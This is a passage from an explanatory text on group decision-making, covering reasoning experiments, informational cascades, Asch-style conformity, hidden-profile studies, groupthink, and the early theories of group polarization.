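| Valid arguments judged correctly | 68% | 81% |
| Invalid arguments judged correctly | 74% | 70% |
| Invalid arguments with believable conclusions judged correctly | 61% | 50% |

Groups did better overall, but by much less than on the card task, and only because of the valid arguments. They did worst on arguments like the one about writers. Massolo and colleagues suggest that when everyone believes a conclusion, they all look for ways to make the argument work and nobody looks for a counterexample. That is what the argumentative theory would predict for a group that agrees. It also shows that demonstrability isn't enough, because the counterexample about writers would settle the matter in seconds only if someone wanted to find it.

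The drop from 61% to 50% is less certain than it looks, because Massolo and colleagues' statistical tests count the 120 students who worked in groups as 120 separate results, although they produced at most 40 group answers. In a second study, 115 students worked alone, then in groups, then alone again. Groups again improved only on valid arguments, but this time the drop on invalid arguments with believable conclusions was too small to distinguish from chance.

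Massolo and Traversi later analysed what appears to be the same group of 115 students and concluded that "truth wins" fitted their answers best. That overstates the case, because when only one member had been right before discussion, the group got the answer right just 27% of the time. The scheme fits well overall largely because several members were usually right beforehand.

Massolo and Traversi also ran a new study with 111 students, using arguments of the same logical forms about abortion. Groups again beat individuals, by 77% to 67%. They found that "majority wins" now fitted better, and suggest that members were defending their political position instead of the logic. That is plausible, but a lone correct member prevailed in 7 of 17 cases, more often than with the factual arguments.

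The abortion results also fit the argumentative theory badly. About 92% of the students supported abortion rights, and two thirds of the groups contained no opponents. The theory predicts that groups whose members agree will be too easy on bad arguments for conclusions they like. Instead, the groups caught more of these than individuals did (75% against 62%) and fewer of the bad arguments for conclusions they disliked (65% against 77%). Perhaps students who knew they were biased tried too hard to correct for it.

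### Six minutes on fake news

News stories are closer to everyday questions, because readers can argue about whether a story is true but can rarely prove it on the spot. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, showed 111 students two false stories and two true ones. One false story claimed that mammograms increase the risk of thyroid cancer, and one true story reported that a Canadian company was selling a version of Nutella containing marijuana. Students rated how likely each story was to be true. They then discussed one false and one true story in groups of three, for six minutes each, and wrote down their own arguments about the other two. Afterwards, they rated all four again in private.

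Students' ratings of the false stories became more accurate after discussion, rising from 3.84 to 4.35 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 is most accurate. After writing alone, they rose only from 3.88 to 4.08, which could be chance. Students also seemed to learn from discussion, since those who had discussed their stories first did better on the next false story they judged alone.

Ratings of the true stories did not improve. If anything, they fell slightly, from 3.30 to 3.15. Carbone and colleagues think this is because a weak argument is enough to raise doubts about a story, while only solid facts can show that it is true. This resembles the result for hidden rules, where groups were better at rejecting bad ideas than at recognising good ones. A less encouraging possibility is that discussion simply made students more suspicious of everything. With only four stories, the experiment can't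 really rule this out.

Better answers spread more easily than worse ones. Of the 45 students whose partners had started out more accurate, 30 improved. Of the 44 whose partners had started out less accurate, only 16 got worse, and 11 improved.

The experiment gives little support to the idea that groups need disagreement. In four groups, all three members initially believed the false story. After discussion, 5 of these 12 people rejected it, although discussion among people who agree would be expected to make them more certain. Twelve people are far too few to settle the question, but the instructions may explain the result. Carbone and colleagues had told the groups to discuss both what suggested that the story was true and what suggested that it was false, which might partly substitute for having a dissenter in the group.

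### What critics dispute

Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary claim is controversial. Some philosophers accept that people reason better in groups but think that reasoning evolved to help groups find the truth, with persuasion as a means. The two positions may be close, since *Natural born arguers*, a later summary of the argumentative theory, describes argument as essentially cooperative because people have to listen and be ready to change their minds. Whichever view is right, the advice about groups depends on whether people today search for reasons one-sidedly and are better at judging other people's reasons than their own, and psychologists can test both directly.

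A more serious worry is that the theory's defenders can explain away its failures. Mercier and Landemore count a discussion as deliberation only if people exchange and evaluate reasons for at least two opinions. By that definition, a like-minded group that talks itself into a mistake wasn't deliberating, so its mistake isn't evidence against deliberation. The mistake does count as evidence under the broader definition, which includes any exchange of reasons. The narrower definition helps explain why discussions go wrong, but a committee can't use it to guarantee that its own discussion will go well.

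Critics can also object that few real questions have demonstrable answers. Trouche and colleagues concede part of this. They discuss a study in which discussion worsened children's answers about speeds on a rotating object. A point near the rim of a wheel moves faster than one near the hub, even though both complete a turn in the same time, and the children hadn't learned to separate these two kinds of speed. Trouche and colleagues argue that, given what the children knew, the wrong answer may have had better arguments behind it. But adults are often in the same position with economics or medicine, so this reply also limits how much the puzzle experiments can show.

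Even when a question has a known answer, a group can get it wrong if members can't prove the answer. In the teaching notes *Group deliberation*, Collins describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike in which people answered questions alone and then in groups. When most of a group's members knew the right answer, the group gave it only 79% of the time.

### Questions without proofs

People seem to know fairly well when discussion will help. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, asked adults and children aged seven to ten whom they would ask for help with various questions. For logic puzzles, they preferred five people who could talk to each other over fifty who answered separately. For questions such as which fruit is most popular in the world, adults and older children preferred separate answers. The study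 measured what people expect to work rather than what does work, but its results match Laughlin's findings.

Many questions lie between these extremes, and argument can still help by ruling out some answers. Richardson and Keil give the example of estimating the distance from New York to Cleveland. Someone who knows that Chicago is about 700 miles from New York, and that Cleveland is on the way, can show that a guess of 900 miles is wrong, but not whether 350 or 450 is closer. Even this partial help can be valuable. Richardson and Keil cite an experiment on numerical estimates in which the average of four small groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers.

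Mercier and Landemore think that the results from logic puzzles carry over in part to political questions, as long as some answers are better than others. In a debate over raising the retirement age, for example, members can check claims about how much money it would save, and arguing about the figures will probably lead the group to better ones. But no calculation shows how many years of free time that money is worth, so members who are right about that can't prove it to the others, as they could with a logic puzzle.

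## Cascades and the loss of independent judgment

People who can't prove an answer to one another can still learn from what others choose. If one journal has rejected a paper, a referee at a second journal who hears about it has some reason to think less of the paper, and a referee at a third who hears about both rejections has more. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) uses this example to introduce the informational cascade, a sequence in which people rationally copy earlier choices and stop revealing what they privately know. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model that year. In these models, a group of rational people with no desire to conform can still leave nearly all of their private knowledge unused.

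### How a lead of two settles the matter

Suppose the members of a committee vote aloud, one after another, on whether a paper is good or bad. Beforehand, the paper is equally likely to be either. Each member has read it and formed a private impression, which is right with probability q, where q > 1/2. Given the paper's true quality, the impressions are independent. Members hear the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, and they all want to be right. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own impression.

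By Bayes' rule, each favourable impression multiplies the odds that the paper is good by q/(1 − q), and each unfavourable one divides them by the same amount. If q is 2/3, that factor is 2. The vote then goes as follows:

1. The first member has only their own impression, so their vote reveals it.
2. If the second member's impression agrees with the first vote, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the odds are back to even and they follow their own impression. Either way, their vote reveals it too.
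3. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out and the third member is in the same position as the first. But if both were "bad", the odds against the paper are 4 to 1. A favourable impression only brings them down to 2 to 1, so the third member votes "bad" regardless.
4. The fourth member knows this and learns nothing from the third vote. They also face odds of 4 to 1, so they vote "bad", and so does everyone after them.

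One contrary impression can cancel a lead of one, but it can't cancel a lead of two.

To find how often the group locks in on the wrong answer, take the members in pairs. Both are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)². Otherwise they split and the next pair starts afresh. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore

(1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

For q = 2/3, this is (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9), or 0.2. Cascades also start quickly. By the tenth vote, one has begun about 98% of the time, and on average fewer than four people reveal anything about the paper.

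If 101 such members pooled their impressions, the majority would be right about 99.97% of the time. If they voted in turn, the majority would be right only about 80% of the time, and adding another million people wouldn't help. Five people voting independently would do almost as well, at 79%. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' basic model, people flip a coin when the evidence is balanced, which makes the second vote less informative and raises the chance of a wrong cascade to 2/7, or about 29%.

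### Why cascades break

A cascade rests on a lead of only two impressions, even when agreement looks overwhelming. Suppose that after a thousand "bad" votes, the committee receives a public report in the paper's favour that is as reliable as one member's impression. The lead drops to one, so the next member who likes the paper has evenly balanced evidence and votes "good". Members are using their own impressions again. In the coin-flip version, slightly weaker evidence is enough to break the cascade, because the second vote may have been a coin flip.

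New public evidence can make a group reconsider, but the group can settle on the wrong answer again. Repeated evidence makes this much less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when private signals are right 75% of the time, people end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time without any public evidence. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with ten.

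They cite a possible real case from a New Mexico village, where a new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later after villagers decided it tasted worse. This fits the model, but it could also be ordinary learning, since people who eat the corn can judge the taste themselves.

### Cascades in the laboratory

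Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory experimentally in 1997. A hidden urn contained either two light balls and one dark one, or two dark balls and one light one, so a single draw matched the urn's majority color two thirds of the time. Six people each saw one draw privately, then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, with a cash reward for being right. In this version of the experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds (73%) in which earlier guesses gave someone good reason to go against their own draw.

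Some people also departed from the theory by sticking with their own draw when they should have copied earlier players. This lowered their own chance of being right but gave later players information that copying would have hidden. In another version, one colour was stronger evidence than the other, so counting draws could give the wrong answer, but about a third of participants seemed to count anyway.

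### Saying what you don't believe

In a reputational cascade, people go along with earlier speakers to avoid disapproval, despite privately disagreeing. Sunstein (2005), in *Group Judgments*, distinguishes this motive from deference to other people's information, although both keep members from disclosing what they know. One of his examples is NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. Investigators found that the agency pressured people to follow a "party line" and that people had difficulty getting minority opinions up the hierarchy.

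A secret ballot can help distinguish reputational cascades from informational ones. Late in a reputational cascade, it would reveal hidden dissent, but at the same stage of an informational cascade it would change nothing, because people now sincerely think the majority is probably right. To preserve their independent judgments, the group would have to hold the ballot before anyone spoke.

Conformity based on punishment and informational cascades also differ in how easily they break. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that the first usually gets stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade gets no stronger after it starts. Conformity based on punishment can also lead to a cascade. If three people agree with the boss out of fear, a newcomer may mistake this for four independent opinions and sincerely adopt the boss's view.

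Organisations can also reward agreement directly. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the laboratory result and added a version that rewarded people for matching one another's reports. Substantial cascades formed in that version too.

### Seeing other people's numbers

A yes-or-no vote doesn't show how close someone came to voting the other way. Numerical answers reveal more, so they might cause fewer cascades. Lee's result, cited by Bikhchandani and colleagues, supports this by showing that people generally converge on the right action when they can choose from a continuous range.

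But seeing other people's numbers can still cause problems. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) found this in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, a study of 144 students in Zurich. In groups of 12, the students answered questions such as how many murders the Swiss authorities had recorded in 2006. They gave five estimates per question and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. They never spoke or gave reasons.

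When students saw others' estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective error barely changed. They also became more confident. A simple identity helps to explain how people can converge without the group improving:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average guess and the truth. It equals individual error, the average squared distance of the guesses from the truth, minus diversity, their average squared distance from the group's average. The five guesses about the 1,000-pound ox were 880, 950, 1,020, 1,070 and 1,130. Their average is 1,010, individual error is 7,820 and diversity is 7,720, so the collective error is 100. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, individual error falls to 2,030 and diversity to 1,930. The collective error is still 100 because the average hasn't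 changed, even though every guess is now closer to the truth.

Someone who asks the group for advice may also get a misleading impression of certainty. If the ox had weighed 1,100 pounds, the original guesses would have fallen on both sides of the true weight, but the revised guesses would all be too low, because the highest is now 1,070. Lorenz and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the true value moved from the middle of the estimates towards the edge.

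"Undermine" therefore fairly describes what happened to the range of estimates and to people's confidence, but it is too strong for the group's average. A reanalysis by Farrell found that individual errors had fallen, as one would expect from the identity. The collective error even fell slightly, though partly by luck. Most students guessed too low, while a few enormous guesses inflated the average. The average first guess for the number of murders, for example, was 838, when the true number was 198. Seeing an inflated average pulled the low guesses up towards the truth.

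### Who sees whom

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the effect depends on the pattern of connections. They ran 13 trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In the decentralized network, everyone had four neighbours. In the star network, one randomly chosen person was the hub, and the other 39 were connected only to the hub. People estimated things like the number of candies in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Twice, they saw the average of their neighbours' guesses and could revise their own. They didn't know the shape of the network, so people at the edge of a star couldn't tell that the "average" they saw was one person's guess.

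Becker (2018), in a doctoral thesis with the same title, gives the changes in error from the first guess to the last:

| | Decentralized | Star, hub pulls towards the truth | Star, hub pulls away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | −43% | +19% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | −48% | +32% |

The mean guess became more accurate in 12 of the 13 trials with decentralized groups. The star networks showed no reliable change overall, because some hubs made their groups more accurate and others made them less accurate. In control groups that revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's, neither the mean nor the median changed significantly. Diversity fell by 43% in the decentralized networks and 42% in the star networks, so losing diversity doesn't by itself make a group less accurate.

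Becker explains the results with a model by Morris DeGroot, in which people move part of the way from their own guess towards their neighbours' average. If everyone in a star network moves halfway, the 39 outer members move towards the hub's guess and the hub moves towards their average. After one revision, the hub's original guess has as much weight in the group's mean as the other 39 combined. In the experiment, the gap between the hub's first guess and the group's initial mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the group's movement. A hub whose guess is further from the truth than the group's mean could still improve that mean by erring in the opposite direction. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a hub who guesses 120 pulls the group towards the truth.

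In a decentralized network where everyone moves by the same fraction, people converge on the mean of their first guesses, and the mean doesn't change. This can improve the median, because people estimating a number of objects tend to guess low, and a few high guesses bring the mean closer to the truth than the median. In Becker's study, the mean also improved, because people with better first guesses revised them less. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 100 and 60, for a mean of 80. If the first moves a tenth of the way to the other's guess and the second moves halfway, they end up at 96 and 80, and the mean rises to 88. Accurate people still revised less after Becker controlled for how closely their neighbours already agreed with them.

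Using simulations based on Lorenz and colleagues' data, Becker also argues that their study was too small to detect such improvements. That seems plausible, but it doesn't remove the problem of unjustified confidence.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect of centralization also depends on how the first guesses are distributed. The Zurich data show why, because the ordinary average was closer to the truth than individual first guesses in only 21% of cases. A group that followed a random student would therefore usually have done better than one that converged on its average.

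### When copying does harm

Becker's decentralized groups improved even though people saw only conclusions, without any reasons. But they all guessed privately first and then revised at the same time. In the cascade model, people speak in turn, so most of them never put their own impression on record. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a group might do better to keep the first several choices hidden until everyone in that batch has chosen. With q = 2/3, the majority of the first eleven would then be right 88% of the time, compared with 80% in a cascade. (A later section covers protocols that begin with private judgments.)

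Sharing evidence can also prevent a permanent cascade. If members could see earlier impressions as well as votes, someone who voted with the majority would still add to what the group knew, and enough contrary impressions would change the group's decision. A committee member might say, "I'm voting no because you both did, but I liked the paper." Bauer and Haret's model shows, though, that it matters whether both sides disclose what they know.

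Highly visible members are harder to avoid, since someone can become central to an ordinary conversation without being appointed. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) argues that exchanging numerical estimates should improve group judgment fairly reliably, whereas open discussion gives extra influence to persuasive or talkative people, whether or not they are accurate.

Having the best-informed person speak first can make a group less accurate. Suppose the first member of a committee is right 70% of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. The second member has reason to copy the first even when their own impression disagrees, and so does everyone after them. The group is then right 70% of the time, down from 80% when the first member was no better than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least informed to go first,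 but find it hard to see how a group would adopt that order spontaneously.

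## Conformity and information that goes unshared

In the cascade models, people copy earlier choices only because copying makes them more likely to be right. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a task in which they should have had little reason to copy, because anyone with normal eyesight could see the right answer.

### The line experiments

Asch invited a student to a test of visual judgment with about seven others. The others were confederates, meaning that they were secretly working for him. The test went as follows:

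1. Everyone looked at a standard line and three comparison lines, one of which was the same length as the standard.
2. They called out their choices in turn. The real participant came second to last and so heard nearly everyone else first.
3. In 6 of the 18 rounds, the confederates answered correctly. In the other 12, they all chose the same wrong line, which was off by at least three quarters of an inch.

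Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of the 12 rounds in which the majority gave a wrong answer. People who judged the lines on their own made almost no mistakes. About a quarter of Asch's participants, however, never went along with the majority.

Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, reported that when one confederate answered correctly, participants made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. Errors fell to 9% even when the dissenting confederate chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Much of the pressure therefore came from the majority's unanimity.

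Errors also fell by about two thirds when participants heard the others' answers but wrote down their own privately. But Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 line experiments from 17 countries and found no significant difference between public and private answers. Only 14 of those experiments kept answers private, so they could have missed a real difference.

Across all 133 experiments, participants went along with the majority 29% of the time on average. The rate was higher in countries whose cultures put more weight on the group, and in the United States it had fallen since the 1950s. Asch's result is therefore real, but his 37% rate doesn't hold across countries and decades.

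### Two reasons to go along

Following Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard (1955), psychologists call the motive behind informational cascades "informational influence" and the motive behind reputational cascades "normative influence." In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) expects normative influence to be strongest when people answer aloud, face to face with the majority.

Paying people for correct answers is one way to tell whether they conform only to avoid standing out or because they think the group may know better. Money should make them more independent in the first case, but it gives them more reason to follow the group in the second. Franzen and Mader describe an eyewitness experiment in which Robert Baron and colleagues found both effects. A cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. The experiment was small,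 with 90 participants in four conditions, but the pattern makes sense.

Franzen and Mader repeated the line experiment with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus and five confederates per group. Participants were wrong in 33% of the rounds in which the confederates were wrong. Among those who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, the figure was 25%. A franc is not much money, so the result doesn't show how people would behave if a mistake had serious consequences.

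The same groups then answered five political questions aloud. In some groups the confederates said yes to the first question and no to the rest, and in the others they did the reverse.

| Should Switzerland give... | Participants saying yes when the group said yes | Participants saying yes when the group said no |
|---|---|---|
| the federal government more power? | 27% | 3% |
| trade unions more power? | 72% | 29% |
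| the employers' association more power? | 44% | 6% |
| citizens more liberties? | 81% | 33% |
| companies more freedom? | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader consider astonishingly close to the 33% for lines. But the two figures measure different things. Nearly everyone gets the lines right alone, so 33% is roughly how far the group moved people from their own view. The political figure compares groups that pushed in opposite directions, so the shift from people's own views may have been about half as large, though this can't be checked because nobody answered the political questions alone.

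An older experiment by Richard Crutchfield did include people who answered alone. Of these, 19% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of people who first saw a group agree. The samples were small (40 and 50 people), but the difference was large even though the answers were anonymous.

*The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* reports an experiment in which 58 participants considered a local political issue. After a discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who only read information that contradicted it. The discussion involved reasons as well as social pressure, so the result can't show how much each contributed. This difficulty is common to questions of value, because someone who gives in to the group about trade unions looks just like someone who was persuaded. Giving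 in is easier to identify when people judge the length of a line, since their answer is plainly wrong.

### When a minority holds out

Serge Moscovici thought that psychologists had focused too much on majorities. In 1969, he and two colleagues showed 36 blue slides to groups of six people, two of whom were confederates, and asked them to name the colour. When the confederates called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.4% of the time. When the confederates called only two thirds of the slides green, the others did so 1.25% of the time, not much more than the 0.25% in groups with no confederates. A minority therefore had some influence if it was consistent, but far less than Asch's majorities.

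Moscovici argued that majorities and minorities also influence people differently. In his view, people go along with a majority in public while keeping their own view. A minority can't make anyone uncomfortable enough to give in, but if it holds its position, people start to wonder what it has seen. In his experiment, participants who had heard the consistent minority later called more of the borderline shades green in a private test.

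Charlan Nemeth also asked how dissent affects people's thinking, whether or not they come to agree with it. In a 1987 experiment with Julianne Kwan, students looked for words in strings of letters such as "tDOGe". Students who learned that a majority had read the capitals backwards, as "GOD", mostly read backwards too. Those who learned that just one person had done so tried reading forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words than the first group.

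A group without a dissenter might appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group. In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Real dissenters prompted more original thinking. With a devil's advocate, members tended to come up with more reasons for the view they already held. One likely explanation is that members can ignore a devil's advocate's arguments without wondering why a sensible person disagrees with them.

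### The candidate nobody prefers

Groups also fail to use what their members know for reasons other than pressure. Suppose four people must choose between two candidates for a teaching job, Diaz and Clark. Diaz has eight strengths and Clark has four, all equally important, but the members have talked to different referees.

| Member | Strengths of Diaz they know about | Strengths of Clark they know about |
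|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 and 2 | all 4 |
| Ben | 3 and 4 | all 4 |
| Cora | 5 and 6 | all 4 |
| Dev | 7 and 8 | all 4 |
| The group together | all 8 | all 4 |

Each member sees four strengths for Clark and two for the other candidate, and so prefers Clark. Without discussion, they would vote unanimously for Clark, the weaker candidate, however independent they are. This is a hidden profile, a task in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone, so it should be the ideal case for deliberation.

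Unfortunately, the facts that would change the decision are also the least likely to come up. Suppose each member mentions any given fact with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact known to *k* members stays out of the discussion only if all *k* fail to mention it, so

P(the fact comes up) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.3, a fact that all four members know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, while a fact that only one member knows comes up with probability 0.3. On average, the group therefore mentions about three of Clark's four strengths and 2.4 of Diaz's eight.

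Ada began the discussion knowing all of Clark's strengths and two of Diaz's, and she can expect to hear an average of 1.8 of Diaz's other six. Even if she weighs everything fairly, she will count more strengths for Diaz than for Clark only 26% of the time, and equal numbers another 32% of the time.

Nobody in this example is biased or afraid to speak. Real people also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, which further reduces Diaz's chances. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, predicted both effects and tested them together.

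Stasser and Titus had groups of four students choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, and B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In others, each member read about only two of A's good qualities but all four of A's bad ones, and about all of B's good qualities but only some of B's bad ones. Stasser and Titus warned the students that other members might have information they lacked.

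| | Everyone read everything | A's good qualities scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Students preferring A before discussion | 67% | 25% |
| Students preferring A after discussion | 85% | 20% |
| Groups choosing A | 83% | 24% |

Discussion moved the second column further from the first, when it should have brought them closer. Afterward, students remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already known. In a third version, Stasser and Titus divided the students' support between B and C, hoping that the disagreement would make them share more information. Only 12% of those groups chose A, the best candidate. The seven groups that chose A across both versions with scattered information all happened to include at least two members who had preferred A from the start.

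"Best" here refers only to a count of the qualities that other students had rated as desirable, and Stasser and Titus say explicitly that this doesn't make A the correct choice. The experiment does show that groups decided differently when members lacked some of the facts than when everyone had all of them.

### Hearing a fact and using it

Other researchers have found the same problem many times. In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information.

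The meta-analysis also compared two measures of how well groups pooled their facts, and *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The share of the scattered facts that came up at all had a correlation of 0.56 with the quality of the decision, while the share of the discussion devoted to those facts had a correlation of only 0.25. This suggests that groups should try to mention every fact at least once and worry less about how long they spend on what everyone knows. Similarly, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that when groups chose which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, only the amount of scattered information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

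But sharing all the facts isn't always enough. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion in which every fact came up. People still hardly ever found the best candidate, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. Nadira Faulmüller and colleagues calculated from later experiments that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged all their information.

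Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie found a related pattern in 1993, when they asked groups of three to predict students' grades from facts such as test scores and attendance. A fact influenced the group's prediction more when more members had known it before the discussion. Gigone and Hastie called this the common-knowledge effect. It arose largely because a widely known fact had already shaped several members' private predictions, and the group's answer stayed close to the average of those predictions.

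Feedback from other members also skews what people share. Andreas Mojzisch and colleagues found that people rated a discussion partner as more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported the rater's preference. This praise led to more facts of the same kind. Repetition adds to the problem, according to *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, because members repeat widely known arguments more often and listeners fail to discount what they have already heard.

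### Groupthink

The best-known account of bad group decisions is Irving Janis's 1972 theory of groupthink. Janis claimed that close-knit groups, especially under stress and with a forceful leader, can want agreement so much that they stop examining alternatives. He drew on histories of American foreign policy. President Kennedy's advisers approved the disastrous Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 although some had serious doubts. Much the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis well a year later, after changing how they worked.

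The stories are persuasive, but Janis chose them knowing how they had turned out. Experiments have given the theory only patchy support. In one of the first, Matie Flowers (1977) found that groups with a directive leader proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, as Janis would expect. The closeness of the members made no difference, although it is central to the theory. Roderick Kramer later reviewed declassified records of the Bay of Pigs decision and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained more of it than a desire for harmony did. The best-supported parts of groupthink are pressure from leaders and silence from doubters, and neither needs a separate theory to explain it.

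### Remedies that researchers have tested

Collecting private judgments before anyone speaks protects a group from cascades and may also reduce the pressure to conform that Asch studied. But it does little to help a group solve a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus's students all recorded their preferences privately before discussion, and most groups still chose the wrong candidate because those preferences were already wrong.

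Exchanging facts before preferences helps more. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups that shared facts first found the best answer, compared with 7% of groups that started with preferences. Members can follow both pieces of advice by writing down their views and keeping them private until the group has shared the facts.

Real disagreement helps too. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, the group hardly ever chose the right one. Groups did better when members initially disagreed, even if all of them were wrong, and best when one was right. This conflicts with Stasser and Titus's result for groups divided between B and C, but that result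 came from only 17 groups, so they could easily have missed an effect. Like Asch's ally, a dissenter can help without being correct, mainly because disagreement in these groups led to more intense discussion.

Assigned disagreement has a mixed record. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues gave each group member a candidate to argue for. The groups discussed more information but, as Nicholson and colleagues note, made no better decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that devil's advocates improved decisions but caused more personal friction. They caution that the benefit may be smaller when the best answer is harder to uncover. A group with no real dissenter may still gain something from appointing a devil's advocate, but it shouldn't expect the same effect as real dissent.

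Assigning expertise looks more promising. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, groups discussing a murder case shared more of their scattered facts and made better decisions when everyone knew which member had extra information about each suspect. Telling only the experts themselves was not enough, because the others had to know whom to ask.

The evidence for talking longer is weaker. In the example with Diaz and Clark, more time might raise the chance that a member mentions a given fact from 0.3 to 0.5. Ada would then end up with more strengths for Diaz 66% of the time, instead of 26%. Studies of real discussions give some support for talking longer, because widely known facts tend to come up before scattered ones, so a group that stops early misses mostly scattered facts. But extra time helps only if members spend it on new facts. Larger groups typically talk longer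 and spend more of that time on what everyone already knows, without deciding any better.

Members' beliefs about the task may matter as much as how long they talk. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed the clues were sufficient to identify the murderer, while others believed they would have to judge from incomplete evidence. The groups that believed the clues were sufficient found the murderer more often, presumably because they kept looking for a decisive clue instead of stopping once they agreed.

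## Why discussion can make views more extreme

A group that fails to solve a hidden profile usually ends up with the view most of its members already held. Discussion can also push a group's average view further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization. The term is confusing because in ordinary speech polarization means a split into two camps, whereas a group that polarizes in this sense often becomes more united.

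### From risk to attitudes

Researchers first noticed the effect in decisions about risk. In 1961, James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, gave people stories about someone choosing between a safe option and a risky one, such as an engineer who could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. He asked them for the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option. Groups accepted worse odds than their members had accepted alone, a result psychologists named the risky shift.

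Later experiments didn't always find that discussion made people bolder. In *Polarization*, a book excerpt published by Chicago Booth, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie describe questions on which discussion made Americans bolder and Taiwanese participants more cautious. Americans also became more cautious about some decisions, such as whether to marry or whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Sunstein and Hastie write that a group's median view before discussion best predicts the direction of the shift. If people rate a product's chance of meeting a sales target from 0 to 8, a group with a median of 6 will usually settle on 7, and a group with a median of 3 on 2.

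In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect isn't specific to risk. After discussion, French students who liked President de Gaulle liked him more, and their dislike of Americans also grew. According to an overview by the database company EBSCO, the researchers concluded that groups are likely to polarize when members feel personally involved in the subject, as few would when judging the length of a line.

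### Lopsided arguments and comparison with others

Suppose five neighbors discuss whether to close their street to cars. Between them, they know six arguments for closing it and two against. Each neighbor knows three of the arguments for and both against, so each leans slightly towards closing the street before the discussion. If they share everything they know, each will have six arguments for and two against, and will lean further towards closing it, even though nobody exaggerated or gave in to pressure. Psychologists call this explanation persuasive-arguments theory.

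In this example, pooling what people know strengthens their first preference, whereas in a hidden profile it would overturn it. Whether the neighbors are now closer to the right answer depends on arguments that none of them has heard. If people on the next street, who would get the extra traffic, know four more arguments against the closure, the full list has six arguments on each side, and discussion has moved the neighbors away from a fair balance.

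The rival explanation is social comparison. People want to be at least as committed as others in their group to the view the group admires. Someone who thinks she cares more about the environment than most may discover that her neighbors care just as much, and take a stronger position to stay ahead of them. If this explanation is right, learning other people's positions should be enough to make views more extreme, even without hearing their reasons.

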